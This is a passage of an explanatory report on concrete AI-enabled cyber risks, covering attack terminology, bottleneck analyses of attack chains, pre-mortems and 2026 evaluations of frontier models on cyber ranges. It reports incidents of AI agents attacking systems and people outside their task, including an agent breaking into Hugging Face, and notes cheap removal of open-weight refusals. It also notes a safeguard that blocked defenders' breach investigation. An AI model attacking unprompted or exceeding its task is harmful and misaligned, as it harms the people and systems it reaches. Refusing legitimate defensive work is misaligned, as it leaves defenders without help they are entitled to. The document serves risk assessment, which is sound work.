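# Identifying concrete cyber risks from frontier AI and using them in security policy

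## What is a concrete AI-enabled cyber risk?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write and analyse software, operate other programs and work at a task for hours without supervision, which makes them useful to both attackers and defenders of computer systems. Models have also attacked systems on several occasions without being told to. Governments and AI developers have to decide which possible harms to prepare for, and a concrete risk helps them more than a general worry about AI and hacking. A concrete risk is a scenario that specifies who or what causes the harm, the target, the steps, the damage and the part that AI plays.

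### The vocabulary of an attack

Suppose a hospital's remote-login software contains a mistake that lets an outsider skip the password check. Security specialists call this mistake a vulnerability. NIST, the US standards agency, lists many definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*. Most describe, with small variations, a weakness in a system, its security procedures, internal controls or implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The weakness can therefore be outside the code, as when a help desk resets passwords for anyone who calls.

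An exploit is the method, often a short program, that an attacker uses to break in through the flaw. If the people who could fix the flaw do not know about it, the flaw is a zero-day, and the hospital cannot install a repair because none exists. Once the flaw becomes public, TechTarget calls it an n-day in *zero-day (computer)*. N-days are still dangerous because many organisations install repairs late, and a published repair gives attackers a strong hint about where to look.

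The threat actor is whoever carries out or attempts the attack. The term covers a teenager with downloaded tools, a ransomware gang and a state intelligence service. Specialists call the most skilled and patient groups advanced persistent threats. According to NCSC New Zealand's *Rarangi kupu Glossary*, such groups keep pursuing a target until they succeed, and they can get into secured networks using both publicly known flaws and flaws they have discovered themselves.

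An attack chain is the ordered series of steps in an attack, from choosing a target to gaining money or causing damage. After getting past the login page, an intruder usually still has to learn the layout of the network, take over an administrator's account, copy or encrypt the files and collect the money. Many defenders describe these steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American organisation MITRE maintains. Its two main levels are tactics, which are the attacker's short-term goals, and techniques, which are the means of reaching them (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). MITRE first released the catalogue in 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The version for company networks described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 227 techniques under 15 tactics.

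The catalogue has limits that matter for AI. It includes a method only after somebody has seen attackers use it. Strom and colleagues also warn against treating it as a checklist, because some techniques consist of ordinary actions. For example, attackers and administrators fixing a connection both run ipconfig, a command that displays a computer's network settings.

Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with a model, compared with the tools already available. The comparison is essential because search engines also help hackers, as Hamin, Lin and Herr pointed out in *AI in cyber and software security* (2024). A model that only repeats a public tutorial provides very little uplift. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can run it on their own machines and modify it, for instance to stop it refusing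 harmful requests. The developer cannot monitor how they use it or take it back.

### Capability and risk

A model's capability is what it can do, while its risk depends on how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Reports on AI and hacking often confuse the two, and a recent British test illustrates why the distinction matters.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attack or defence skills. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The models started with a network connection but no login details, and had to recover the research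 zone administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

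This is strong evidence of capability, because the newer models succeeded every time at something their predecessor could not do at all. It is much weaker evidence of risk. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the Windows protections, and no human defenders were watching the network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The test could therefore overstate or understate the risk, and there is no obvious way to work out the net effect. A simulation also cannot measure how many people want to attack a company like this one, or what the theft would cost it.

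AI developers still mostly write their safety rules in terms of capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, a threshold set directly on risk would measure the right thing but would depend on uncertain estimates of future events. It says capability is a less direct measure that developers can test more easily, though still with difficulty.

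### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts often get from capability to risk with a rule of thumb. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet linked to a joint project with the Future of Life Institute, presents risk as a function of three things. Threat is who acts and why, including what they are able to do. Vulnerability is where systems are open to failure, manipulation or misuse. Consequence is what happens when they fail, and how far and how long the harm extends. In the longer companion report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), the relation takes the form of a product:

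Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat = Intent × Capability

Replacing threat with its components gives the formula four factors: intent, capability, vulnerability and consequence. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to capability, and even there a gap remains, because the formula refers to the attacker's capability. A model adds to that capability only to the extent that the attacker can obtain and use the model.

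Because the factors are multiplied, a large value for one need not mean a large risk. A hospital that has installed the repair for a flaw is protected from an exploit for that flaw, however skilled the exploit's author. A hospital with good backups may still suffer the break-in, but it recovers sooner. Connections between organisations, by contrast, increase the risk. The NotPetya malware spread automatically between systems and caused disruption far beyond its original target.

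The Federation of American Scientists calls the formula a heuristic and not a literal equation, because attackers adapt and a change in one factor can change another. If hospitals keep better backups, for example, a gang can threaten to publish patient records instead of locking them, which partly offsets the benefit of the backups. A number calculated from the formula therefore shouldn't be trusted. The formula is most useful for identifying which factor a given fact or policy changes.

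### Where the risk comes from

Most discussion concerns people who misuse a model, which has already happened. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, and MITRE has added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to its catalogue. These cases establish that attackers use AI, but not how much worse AI made the attacks, which Hamin and colleagues had already identified in 2024 as the real question.

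A model can also attack without instruction. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) cites an incident in which AI agents under test acted against real people, outside the scope of their task, one of several such incidents at different organisations. The formula fits this case poorly, since no human intends the harm and it is unclear what "intent" would mean for the model. NIST's definition of *threat source* partly covers the case, because it includes situations that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability as well as deliberate exploitation. The Federation of American Scientists goes further and considers AI systems that become threat actors themselves, though it ties this to the view that AI is on a path to far greater autonomy, a view many experts dispute.

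The remaining source of risk is that defenders may fail to gain or use the capability that attackers already have. It is easy to overlook because it involves no new attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that organisations that lag behind their peers in security will invest more in defence, but probably only after suffering substantial damage. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that AI could transform American cyber defence, but only if someone deploys it. This complicates any policy of restricting access to AI. Keeping a strong model away from criminals lowers the threat, but if the same rule keeps it away from a hospital's two-person IT department, the hospital remains as vulnerable as before.

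### Rewriting a vague claim

"AI will make hacking easier" is probably true and almost useless. It leaves open who finds hacking easier, by how much and compared with what, and hardly any observation could count against it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers write threat scenarios that specify the actor, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. Here is the claim rewritten in that spirit, with invented figures:

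> Four criminals who can run rented ransomware but cannot write exploits target regional hospitals that take about three weeks to install security updates. When a maker of remote-login software releases an update, they use an AI model to identify the flaw it fixes and write an exploit within a day. They break into hospitals that have not yet installed the update, use the model to reach an administrator's account, copy patient records, encrypt the files and demand a ransom. Each hospital loses access to its electronic records for two weeks and cancels operations. The model provides the exploit and the route to the administrator's account, which would otherwise have required a specialist the group could not afford, but it does not help launder the money.

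Any part of this could be wrong. Hospitals may install urgent fixes within hours, as the NCSC advises. The group may have been able to buy the exploit cheaply anyway, in which case the uplift is small. Or a lack of exploits may not have been what limited the group. The Golden Gate Institute for AI, in *AI and Cybersecurity*, criticises the assumption that automating part of an attack must produce many more successful attacks, and gives the example of attackers who hold back because they fear retaliation. Similarly, if the four criminals can launder only one ransom a month, a faster way into hospitals changes little. The same institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* adds the condition that the same advance must not help defenders as much as attackers.

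Some of these questions have only recently become testable. In 2024 Hamin and colleagues listed AI agents that could link several phases of an attack among the developments that would help hackers most, and their evidence on models' ability to find flaws was mixed. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete The Last Ones, its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A familiar objection to such exercises is that they test whether a model can find a route the designers planted. That objection does not apply to the later Zero Energy test, which had no planted route and in which the models found paths that AISI had not intentionally put there.

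That comes close to the middle of the hospital scenario, where the intruder moves from a first foothold to an administrator's account. AISI did not learn whether the models could have broken in from outside, because a misconfigured router gave them access to internal systems from the start. Mathur reports that AISI will test both starting positions, outside and inside the network, in the next version. Help Net Security notes that AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. That measurement is needed to assess the hospital scenario, in which four criminals use a model.

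### From scenario to policy

Engineering-style framing describes a risk as a specified path to failure, with a likelihood, a severity, a control and a way to test the control. Critical infrastructure already has such methods. Cyber-informed engineering, as INL (the Idaho National Laboratory) describes it, starts from the functions that must not fail and redesigns systems so that no digital attack can cause the worst failures. For the hospital, the control might be a copy of essential patient records on a machine with no network connection. The test is to switch off the main system on a planned day and see whether the wards can still work. A developer could add its own control by training the model to refuse to write exploits, and test it by hiring people to try to get around the refusals, though this control is much less effective for an open-weight model.

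Frontier model security policy is the set of rules for testing frontier models, releasing them, giving people access to them and protecting them from theft. One example of an access rule is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, access to the Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive work, according to United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026). Protecting a model from theft largely means securing its parameters, or weights, because a thief who copies them can use the model without the developer's monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises a July 2025 roundtable where fifty experts discussed weight security among other subjects.

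Broad governance means rules and institutions that apply across many risks, such as transparency duties, audits, liability and international agreements. These can make someone answerable for the hospital attack even if nobody predicted it. The Federation of American Scientists takes this approach, proposing five "pillars" that range from testing to resilience after an attack, all supported by government expertise and coordination. In practice, policy proposals combine broad governance with model security policy. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and the balance between cyber offence and defence, recommends two model security policies: better evaluation of models' cyber abilities and stronger information security at their developers. It also recommends export controls, clearer liability for cyber harms and global norms, which would apply well beyond any one scenario.

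## How are attacks broken into steps to find where AI matters?

A model that writes exploits helps the four criminals in the hospital scenario only to the extent that a lack of exploits was holding them back. A bottleneck is a step that limits how many attacks happen or succeed because it is expensive, difficult or requires something scarce. In bottleneck analysis, the analyst writes out the attack chain, finds the bottlenecks, and asks whether AI helps attackers get past them. Google DeepMind and the Golden Gate Institute for AI have both used this method, but they mean different things by "bottleneck", which affects their conclusions.

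### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Developers test models on hacking puzzles, but a hospital cannot use a model's high score to decide what to buy or fix. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) therefore proposes measuring the cost of attacks instead. Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger is that AI makes the expensive stages of an attack cheap. For example, finding a zero-day can take an expert months, which has helped limit complex attacks to well-funded groups. They wanted a set of typical attacks whose costs they could re-estimate as models improve, much as statisticians measure inflation by repeatedly pricing a basket of typical goods.

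To fill the basket they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with lists of major incidents and breach reports from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The records of AI use draw on the activity of known state-linked groups from more than 20 countries on Gemini, Google's family of models. Much of what these groups wanted was mundane. They looked up published flaws, asked for more persuasive fraudulent emails and tried to pick out sensitive documents in large stores of data. From all this the team chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

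- phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages.

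The 12,000 records are a limited sample of how attackers use AI. They mostly cover groups that Google had already identified, using Google's own model, so they would not include a criminal running an open-weight model at home. They also count attempts to use AI, which may not have led to successful attacks.

The next stage was to find the bottlenecks. Ten offensive-security experts at Google estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. They split each attack into the seven phases of a well-known attack chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin. For each phase, they estimated any direct spending and how many days a median Google security expert would need without AI. A second expert checked or compared every estimate. The team priced the working time at $500,000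 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Weaponisation | Builds the malware or exploit | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
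| Exploitation | Triggers the flaw | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting presence | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | Directs the malware remotely | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

The last figure comes almost entirely from SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign. Without it, the average cost of actions on objectives falls to $16,500.

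These shares allow a rough calculation that Rodriguez and colleagues did not make. If a phase takes a share *s* of an attack's cost and AI makes that phase free, the same budget pays for 1/(1 − *s*) times as many attacks. For weaponisation, the most expensive phase, this is 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.6 times as many, and for exploitation it is only about 1.1 times.

A real attacker could gain less than this, because malware can be reused once it is written. An attacker without skilled staff could gain far more. The survey assumed that a competent Google employee would do the work, and the hospital gang has nobody like that. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* pictures each actor on a ladder with some of the rungs already in place, so the same model creates very different risks for a novice, a trained expert and a state. The gang could not write an exploit at all before,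 and a percentage of total cost does not capture the effect of gaining that ability.

In the remaining stages, the team chose tests aimed at the bottlenecks and ran a model through them. The tests were 50 unpublished challenges from the company Pattern Labs. In each one, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", by breaking into a system or evading detection, using at most 30 commands. The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that has long since been superseded, so the results are out of date. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on an approach that had failed.

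The model's success rate varied by skill. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which means avoiding detection and identification, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and about 6% at exploiting flaws. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), a summary of the work, concluded that models of the time were unlikely, in isolation, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. It also said that other tests neglected evasion and persistence, the ability to stay inside a system, where AI could be particularly effective. The 40% success rate at operational security supports the point about evasion, although each percentage is based on few challenges. The full paper also lists reconnaissance among the neglected phases in which models show promise, but the 11% success rate at gathering information is weak evidence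 for that.

The team aimed to produce a "cost differential score", a measure of how much a model reduces the cost of attacks. It mainly published success rates, with a chart of potential savings inferred from them. Success rates are not a reliable measure of savings, because a model can solve a challenge without saving an attacker any money, or save hours of work without finishing the challenge. The 30-command limit also makes the test a poor guide to agents that work for hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's Zero Energy range.

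### Why there are not twice as many attacks

The Golden Gate Institute for AI instead starts by asking why attackers who carry out, say, 1,000 attacks of some kind every week don't carry out 2,000. Its draft report divides the possible causes into falling returns and "thermostatic" effects.

A step has falling returns when it gets harder the more an attacker does of it. For example, a group that sends scam emails to a company's staff starts with the people who are easiest to identify and research, so later targets take more work for less reward. The institute calls a step rate-limiting when its returns fall steeply. This test differs from DeepMind's. A step that takes 30% of the budget isn't rate-limiting if an attacker can do twice as much of it for twice the money. A cheap step can be rate-limiting if, for instance, only a handful of people will launder stolen money.

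A thermostatic effect occurs when a rise in attacks provokes responses that bring attacks back down. Victims train their staff, software companies fix flaws and police pay more attention. One expert quoted in Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* said that ransomware groups rush to use an attractive new exploit, run out of vulnerable organisations within a couple of weeks and then go quiet until the next one. Attackers also anticipate these responses. They hold back valuable zero-days because using one can reveal it, and one ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate hit a children's hospital.

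The institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase the number of attacks if it meets three conditions:

- It helps with all of the rate-limiting steps.
- No important thermostatic effect is in play.
- It does not help defenders to the same degree.

The same advance can meet these conditions for one kind of attack but not for a similar one. A crude denial-of-service attack floods a site with traffic from many hijacked machines, and attackers may run out of machines that are easy to hijack. AI does little about that, so the institute expects only marginal growth in these attacks. A subtler version ties up a website by imitating real visitors, for example by filling in its forms. The main obstacle is the labour of tailoring the attack to each site, which a model can take over, so the institute expects these attacks to increase.

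The conditions concern the number of attacks, but harm can rise even if that number doesn't. The institute points out that AI could make each attack better targeted or harder to detect, which helps attackers without provoking the response that more attacks would. The hospital gang might do more damage with each attack without attacking more often.

### Targeted phishing, step by step

The institute's most complete worked example is targeted phishing, in which attackers tailor a deceptive message to each recipient. Suppose a group wants to get into a company through one employee's computer, spread through the network, and steal data it can sell. The institute goes through the steps of this attack and estimates what level of AI would relieve each bottleneck. It defines an agent as a system that can carry out a long series of actions reasonably reliably in a messy environment, and AGI as a system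 at least as capable as a typical human expert at most commonplace tasks.

| Step | Bottleneck? | AI that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Set up servers and tools | No | |
| Choose and research targets | Yes | An agent, until viable victims run out |
| Persuade the victim | Yes | A model at the level of GPT-4, or an agent for longer conversations |
| Break in and control the first computer | No | |
| Move to other computers | Yes | A specially trained agent for part of the work, AGI for all of it |
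| Gain administrator rights | Yes | A specially trained agent for part of the work, AGI for all of it |
| Find and extract valuable data | Yes | An agent for part of the work, AGI for all of it |
| Turn the data into money | Sometimes | An agent for transfers, AGI for negotiating a sale |

The table explains why better phishing emails might change little. Suppose, with invented figures, that the group could research enough targets for 12 successful thefts a month and write enough emails for 15, but its one skilled hacker can spread through only 3 networks. It can sell the data from 4 thefts. If no step can stand in for another, the monthly total is the smallest of these numbers:

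Thefts = min(12, 15, 3, 4) = 3

A model that writes ten times as many emails leaves the total at 3, while one that replaces the hacker raises it to 4, because selling the data becomes the new limit. In the calculation based on DeepMind's shares, by contrast, any saving allows at least some extra attacks. That calculation is closer to the truth when the group can move its money and people from one step to another, which a state agency can do more easily than four criminals can.

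Not every phishing attack needs the whole chain. An attacker who only wants to trick someone into transferring money doesn't need to spread through a network. The institute expects agents to increase mass scams of this kind, especially those that require a long exchange with the victim. It doubts that scams aimed at a few wealthy or powerful people will grow much, because the number of such targets is limited. It expects break-ins that spread across a company's network to increase more slowly, and thinks a substantial rise may not come before AGI.

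That part of the forecast is out of date. According to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *AI Capability Levels*, no agents were good enough to have a major impact on cybersecurity as of May 2025. By 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *the ai security landscape* described frontier agents that can perform complex cyber tasks autonomously, including finding new flaws. The models that solved Zero Energy spread through a simulated company network without human help. The institute had thought that even a specially trained agent might need human help with this.

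Models have not been shown to automate the other steps in the table in the same way. AISI told the models what to take, so Zero Energy did not test whether they could recognise valuable data. The test also had no victims to persuade or buyers to find. Nobody was watching the network, although the institute had specifically worried that a clumsy AI intruder would generate enough extra traffic to give itself away. Models became very good at spreading through networks while their ability to sell stolen data remained unproven, whereas the institute's levels encouraged readers to expect that the later steps would be automated together, with AGI. In the invented example, this uneven progress raises the group's thefts from 3 to 4.

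### Starting from the disaster

A pre-mortem works in the opposite direction. Researchers assume that a disaster has already happened and reason backwards to what allowed it. In October 2026, researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem about AI-enabled terrorism. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, explained it in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*.

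The imagined event is an attack by terrorists that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The team chose these thresholds because certain frontier AI laws use some of them to define a critical incident or critical risk. Casper expects the attack to be biological, chemical or digital, the areas that companies and government institutes already worry about most. He argues that a closed model, which people can reach only through its developer, is hard to misuse consistently if the developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, trains the model to refuse, and monitors requests and accounts. The attackers would therefore probably have used a closed model without good safeguards, or an open-weight model. Removing an open-weight model's refusals costs a few thousand dollars at most, and Casper says that Hugging Face, the largest site for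 sharing such models, already hosts about 15,000 altered this way.

For the hospital, a pre-mortem would start by assuming that two weeks of operations had been cancelled, then work back to the causes. These might include the criminals' AI model and the lack of an offline copy of the patient records. Both versions of bottleneck analysis focus on what attackers find difficult, so they are less likely to reveal a failure in the hospital's own planning. Casper gives another purpose for pre-mortems, which is to prepare for a better-informed discussion in the aftermath if prevention fails.

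A pre-mortem cannot show that a disaster is likely, because it assumes the disaster happens. Casper is confident that something will eventually happen, because harmful AI capabilities have spread so reliably in the past. But CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* warns that many claims about AI and terrorism rest on speculative worst cases. It predicts that extremists will use ordinary commercial and open-source tools opportunistically, with effects that build up gradually. Both could be right, since a series of small improvements can still end in a large attack, but the CSIS warning is a good reason not to read the Belfer scenario as a forecast.

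Casper says that open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months, so he predicts that one with the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might appear around Christmas 2026. The timing matters for the Golden Gate Institute's phishing forecast, which assumed that attackers would get capable agents only once a wealthy organisation released one. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so a model of that standard would not necessarily defeat a well-protected network. But users can train an open-weight model further after its release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging such a model by what a well-resourced user could get out of it with that training, and therefore treating it as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed model.

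### Who chooses the scenarios

Rodriguez and colleagues chose their scenarios from records, which makes the choice easy to defend but limits it to what has already happened. The Golden Gate Institute picked attacks that were either very common or strategically important. It has published its analyses of phishing and denial of service, but not yet those of website breaches, supply-chain attacks and state attacks on critical infrastructure, which include some of the cases that worry governments most. The Belfer team deliberately picked one of the more dramatic possibilities.

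The people consulted also shape the results. DeepMind's ten experts all work for Google and specialise in breaking into systems. The attack chain for which they estimated costs ends when the attacker has stolen or destroyed something, so it leaves out money laundering. The Golden Gate Institute, which worked with the security specialist Carey Nachenberg and a panel of outside experts, criticises DeepMind for this omission and for ignoring how defenders respond. It also acknowledges that DeepMind's analysis is far more detailed than its own and has much better data behind it. One member of the Institute's panel argued that states attacking infrastructure already succeed cheaply without AI and are limited by their intelligence about the target. If so, even a very hard test of exploit-writing would reveal little about that threat.

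### Attacks that do not fit the chain

A basket of past attacks does not include new kinds of attack. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) see this as the central weakness of current risk analysis, because analysts cannot assign probabilities to catastrophes they have not thought of. Rodriguez and colleagues intend to keep updating their basket, which helps once a new attack has appeared somewhere. A pre-mortem can begin with an unprecedented event, but someone still has to imagine it, and people have misjudged cyber catastrophes before. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* describes warnings around 2010 of a digital attack on the scale of 9/11, which has not happened, and examines whether AI will change that.

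AI may also remove the need for a step. In the phishing example, the attackers research employees because they need someone to deceive. If a model can find a flaw in the company's public website, they no longer depend on the "finite pool" of gullible staff. An analyst who asks only how much AI speeds up each existing step will miss this. AI can also weaken attackers' reasons for restraint. They ration zero-days because they are expensive to find, so a model that finds them cheaply gives attackers less reason to hold back. The number of potential victims can grow too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes organisations that spend little on security because they assume nobody has enough reason to attack them, and cheaper attacks make that assumption false.

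The methods work least well when there is no human attacker. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a case discussed in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Defenders can still use the phases of the chain to describe such a break-in and decide where to look for an intruder. But the economics no longer apply, because an agent does not need to launder money and there is no reason to expect it to hold back for fear of prosecution, as a gang does. There is also no person to study in advance, which limits approaches such as the one in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which aims to characterise likely attackers before a developer releases a model.

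The defenders in the Hugging Face case also faced a bottleneck. Hugging Face staff wanted to use Anthropic's Opus model to investigate the breach, but its cybersecurity safeguards blocked the work, so they switched to an open-weight model. The Golden Gate Institute's third condition concerns whether an advance helps defenders as much as attackers, and in this case that depended on which models could be used for the investigation.

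## What do tests of AI models show about attack capability?

After finding the bottlenecks in an attack, an analyst still needs to know whether a model can get past them. Testers set models short security puzzles, ask them to find flaws in real software, or give them a simulated network to break into. They can also compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. These tests measure different things, which is why some results from 2026 seem to conflict.

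### Security puzzles

Capture-the-flag puzzles, such as the ones Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini, are popular because they are cheap to run and easy to mark. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code).

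AISI records that models progressed from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to their first successes on expert-level ones in 2025. In a spring 2026 comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert tasks on average and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that this gap is within the margin of error, and that all current frontier models have been fully solving the basic tasks since at least February 2026. Testers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score close to full marks. A saturated benchmark can't show which of those models is the most capable, or whether the next one is better.

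Puzzles are also a poor guide to whole attacks. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved away from public puzzles because they were unrealistic, too simple and bad at representing defenders who monitor their systems. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), AI teams in an April 2025 contest solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as the 403 human teams, but the humans did far better on the final, multi-step challenges.

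Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If a model completes each step of an attack with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attack, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. A model that succeeds at 90% of individual steps would finish a 32-step attack only about 3% of the time. To finish 60% of the time, it would need to succeed at more than 98% of steps. The formula underestimates the chances of a model that can notice a mistake and try something else, so the ability to recover from failure matters a great deal in long attacks, and most puzzles are too short to test it.

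### Finding flaws in real software

FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from the testing company Irregular, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware without the flaws that puzzle designers plant for models to find. The model receives a goal that the testers can check, and reaching it may require finding a new vulnerability or a way to exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

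*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which Irregular produced with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of these challenges, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish, and a set of narrower "atomic" challenges.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
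| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Irregular had sorted the challenges into these tiers by predicted difficulty. The results show that its predictions are an unreliable guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a tier as a warning threshold.

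The flaws themselves are better evidence than the percentages. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and Irregular describes three of them. One, in a widely used open-source database system, would let an attacker who could reach the database over a network run commands on the server. This is close to what the hospital gang lacks. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that confines such code, and a real attacker would need a second flaw to get past it. The third let a phone app with permission to read text messages change or delete them too. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the organisations responsible. It is withholding the technical details because the flaws may still be present in systems in use, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious they are.

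Models hardly improved at evading detection. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was best at avoiding detection and worst at exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra was best at exploiting flaws and worst at avoiding detection. The two sets of challenges differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but models seem to have improved much faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. If so, a hospital that can detect an intruder and respond quickly still has valuable protection.

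### The Last Ones

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine its skills over a long attack. The American security company SpecterOps built AISI's earlier ranges, which were networks containing a deliberate chain of vulnerabilities. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* describes the company's ranges as having known completion paths based on attacks its staff have carried out for clients.

The Last Ones is a test range that imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections). The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether the model could break in. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented”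 attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

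With only ten attempts each, these rates are rough, and chance alone could easily produce the difference between 3 and 6 successes. The results show that Mythos Preview could complete the attack, but not that it became twice as reliable within weeks. An attacker may not need it to be reliable. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). In a real company, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

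Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that the test range, The Last Ones, had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

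### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps. The NCSC helped to review its security architecture. The range had no planted route to the target, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, second-hand, that the NCSC's review had not found a complete one. This suggests that the route was not obvious, but it does not show that human experts would have failed, because reviewing a design is much easier than attacking a network for days. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

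AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security.

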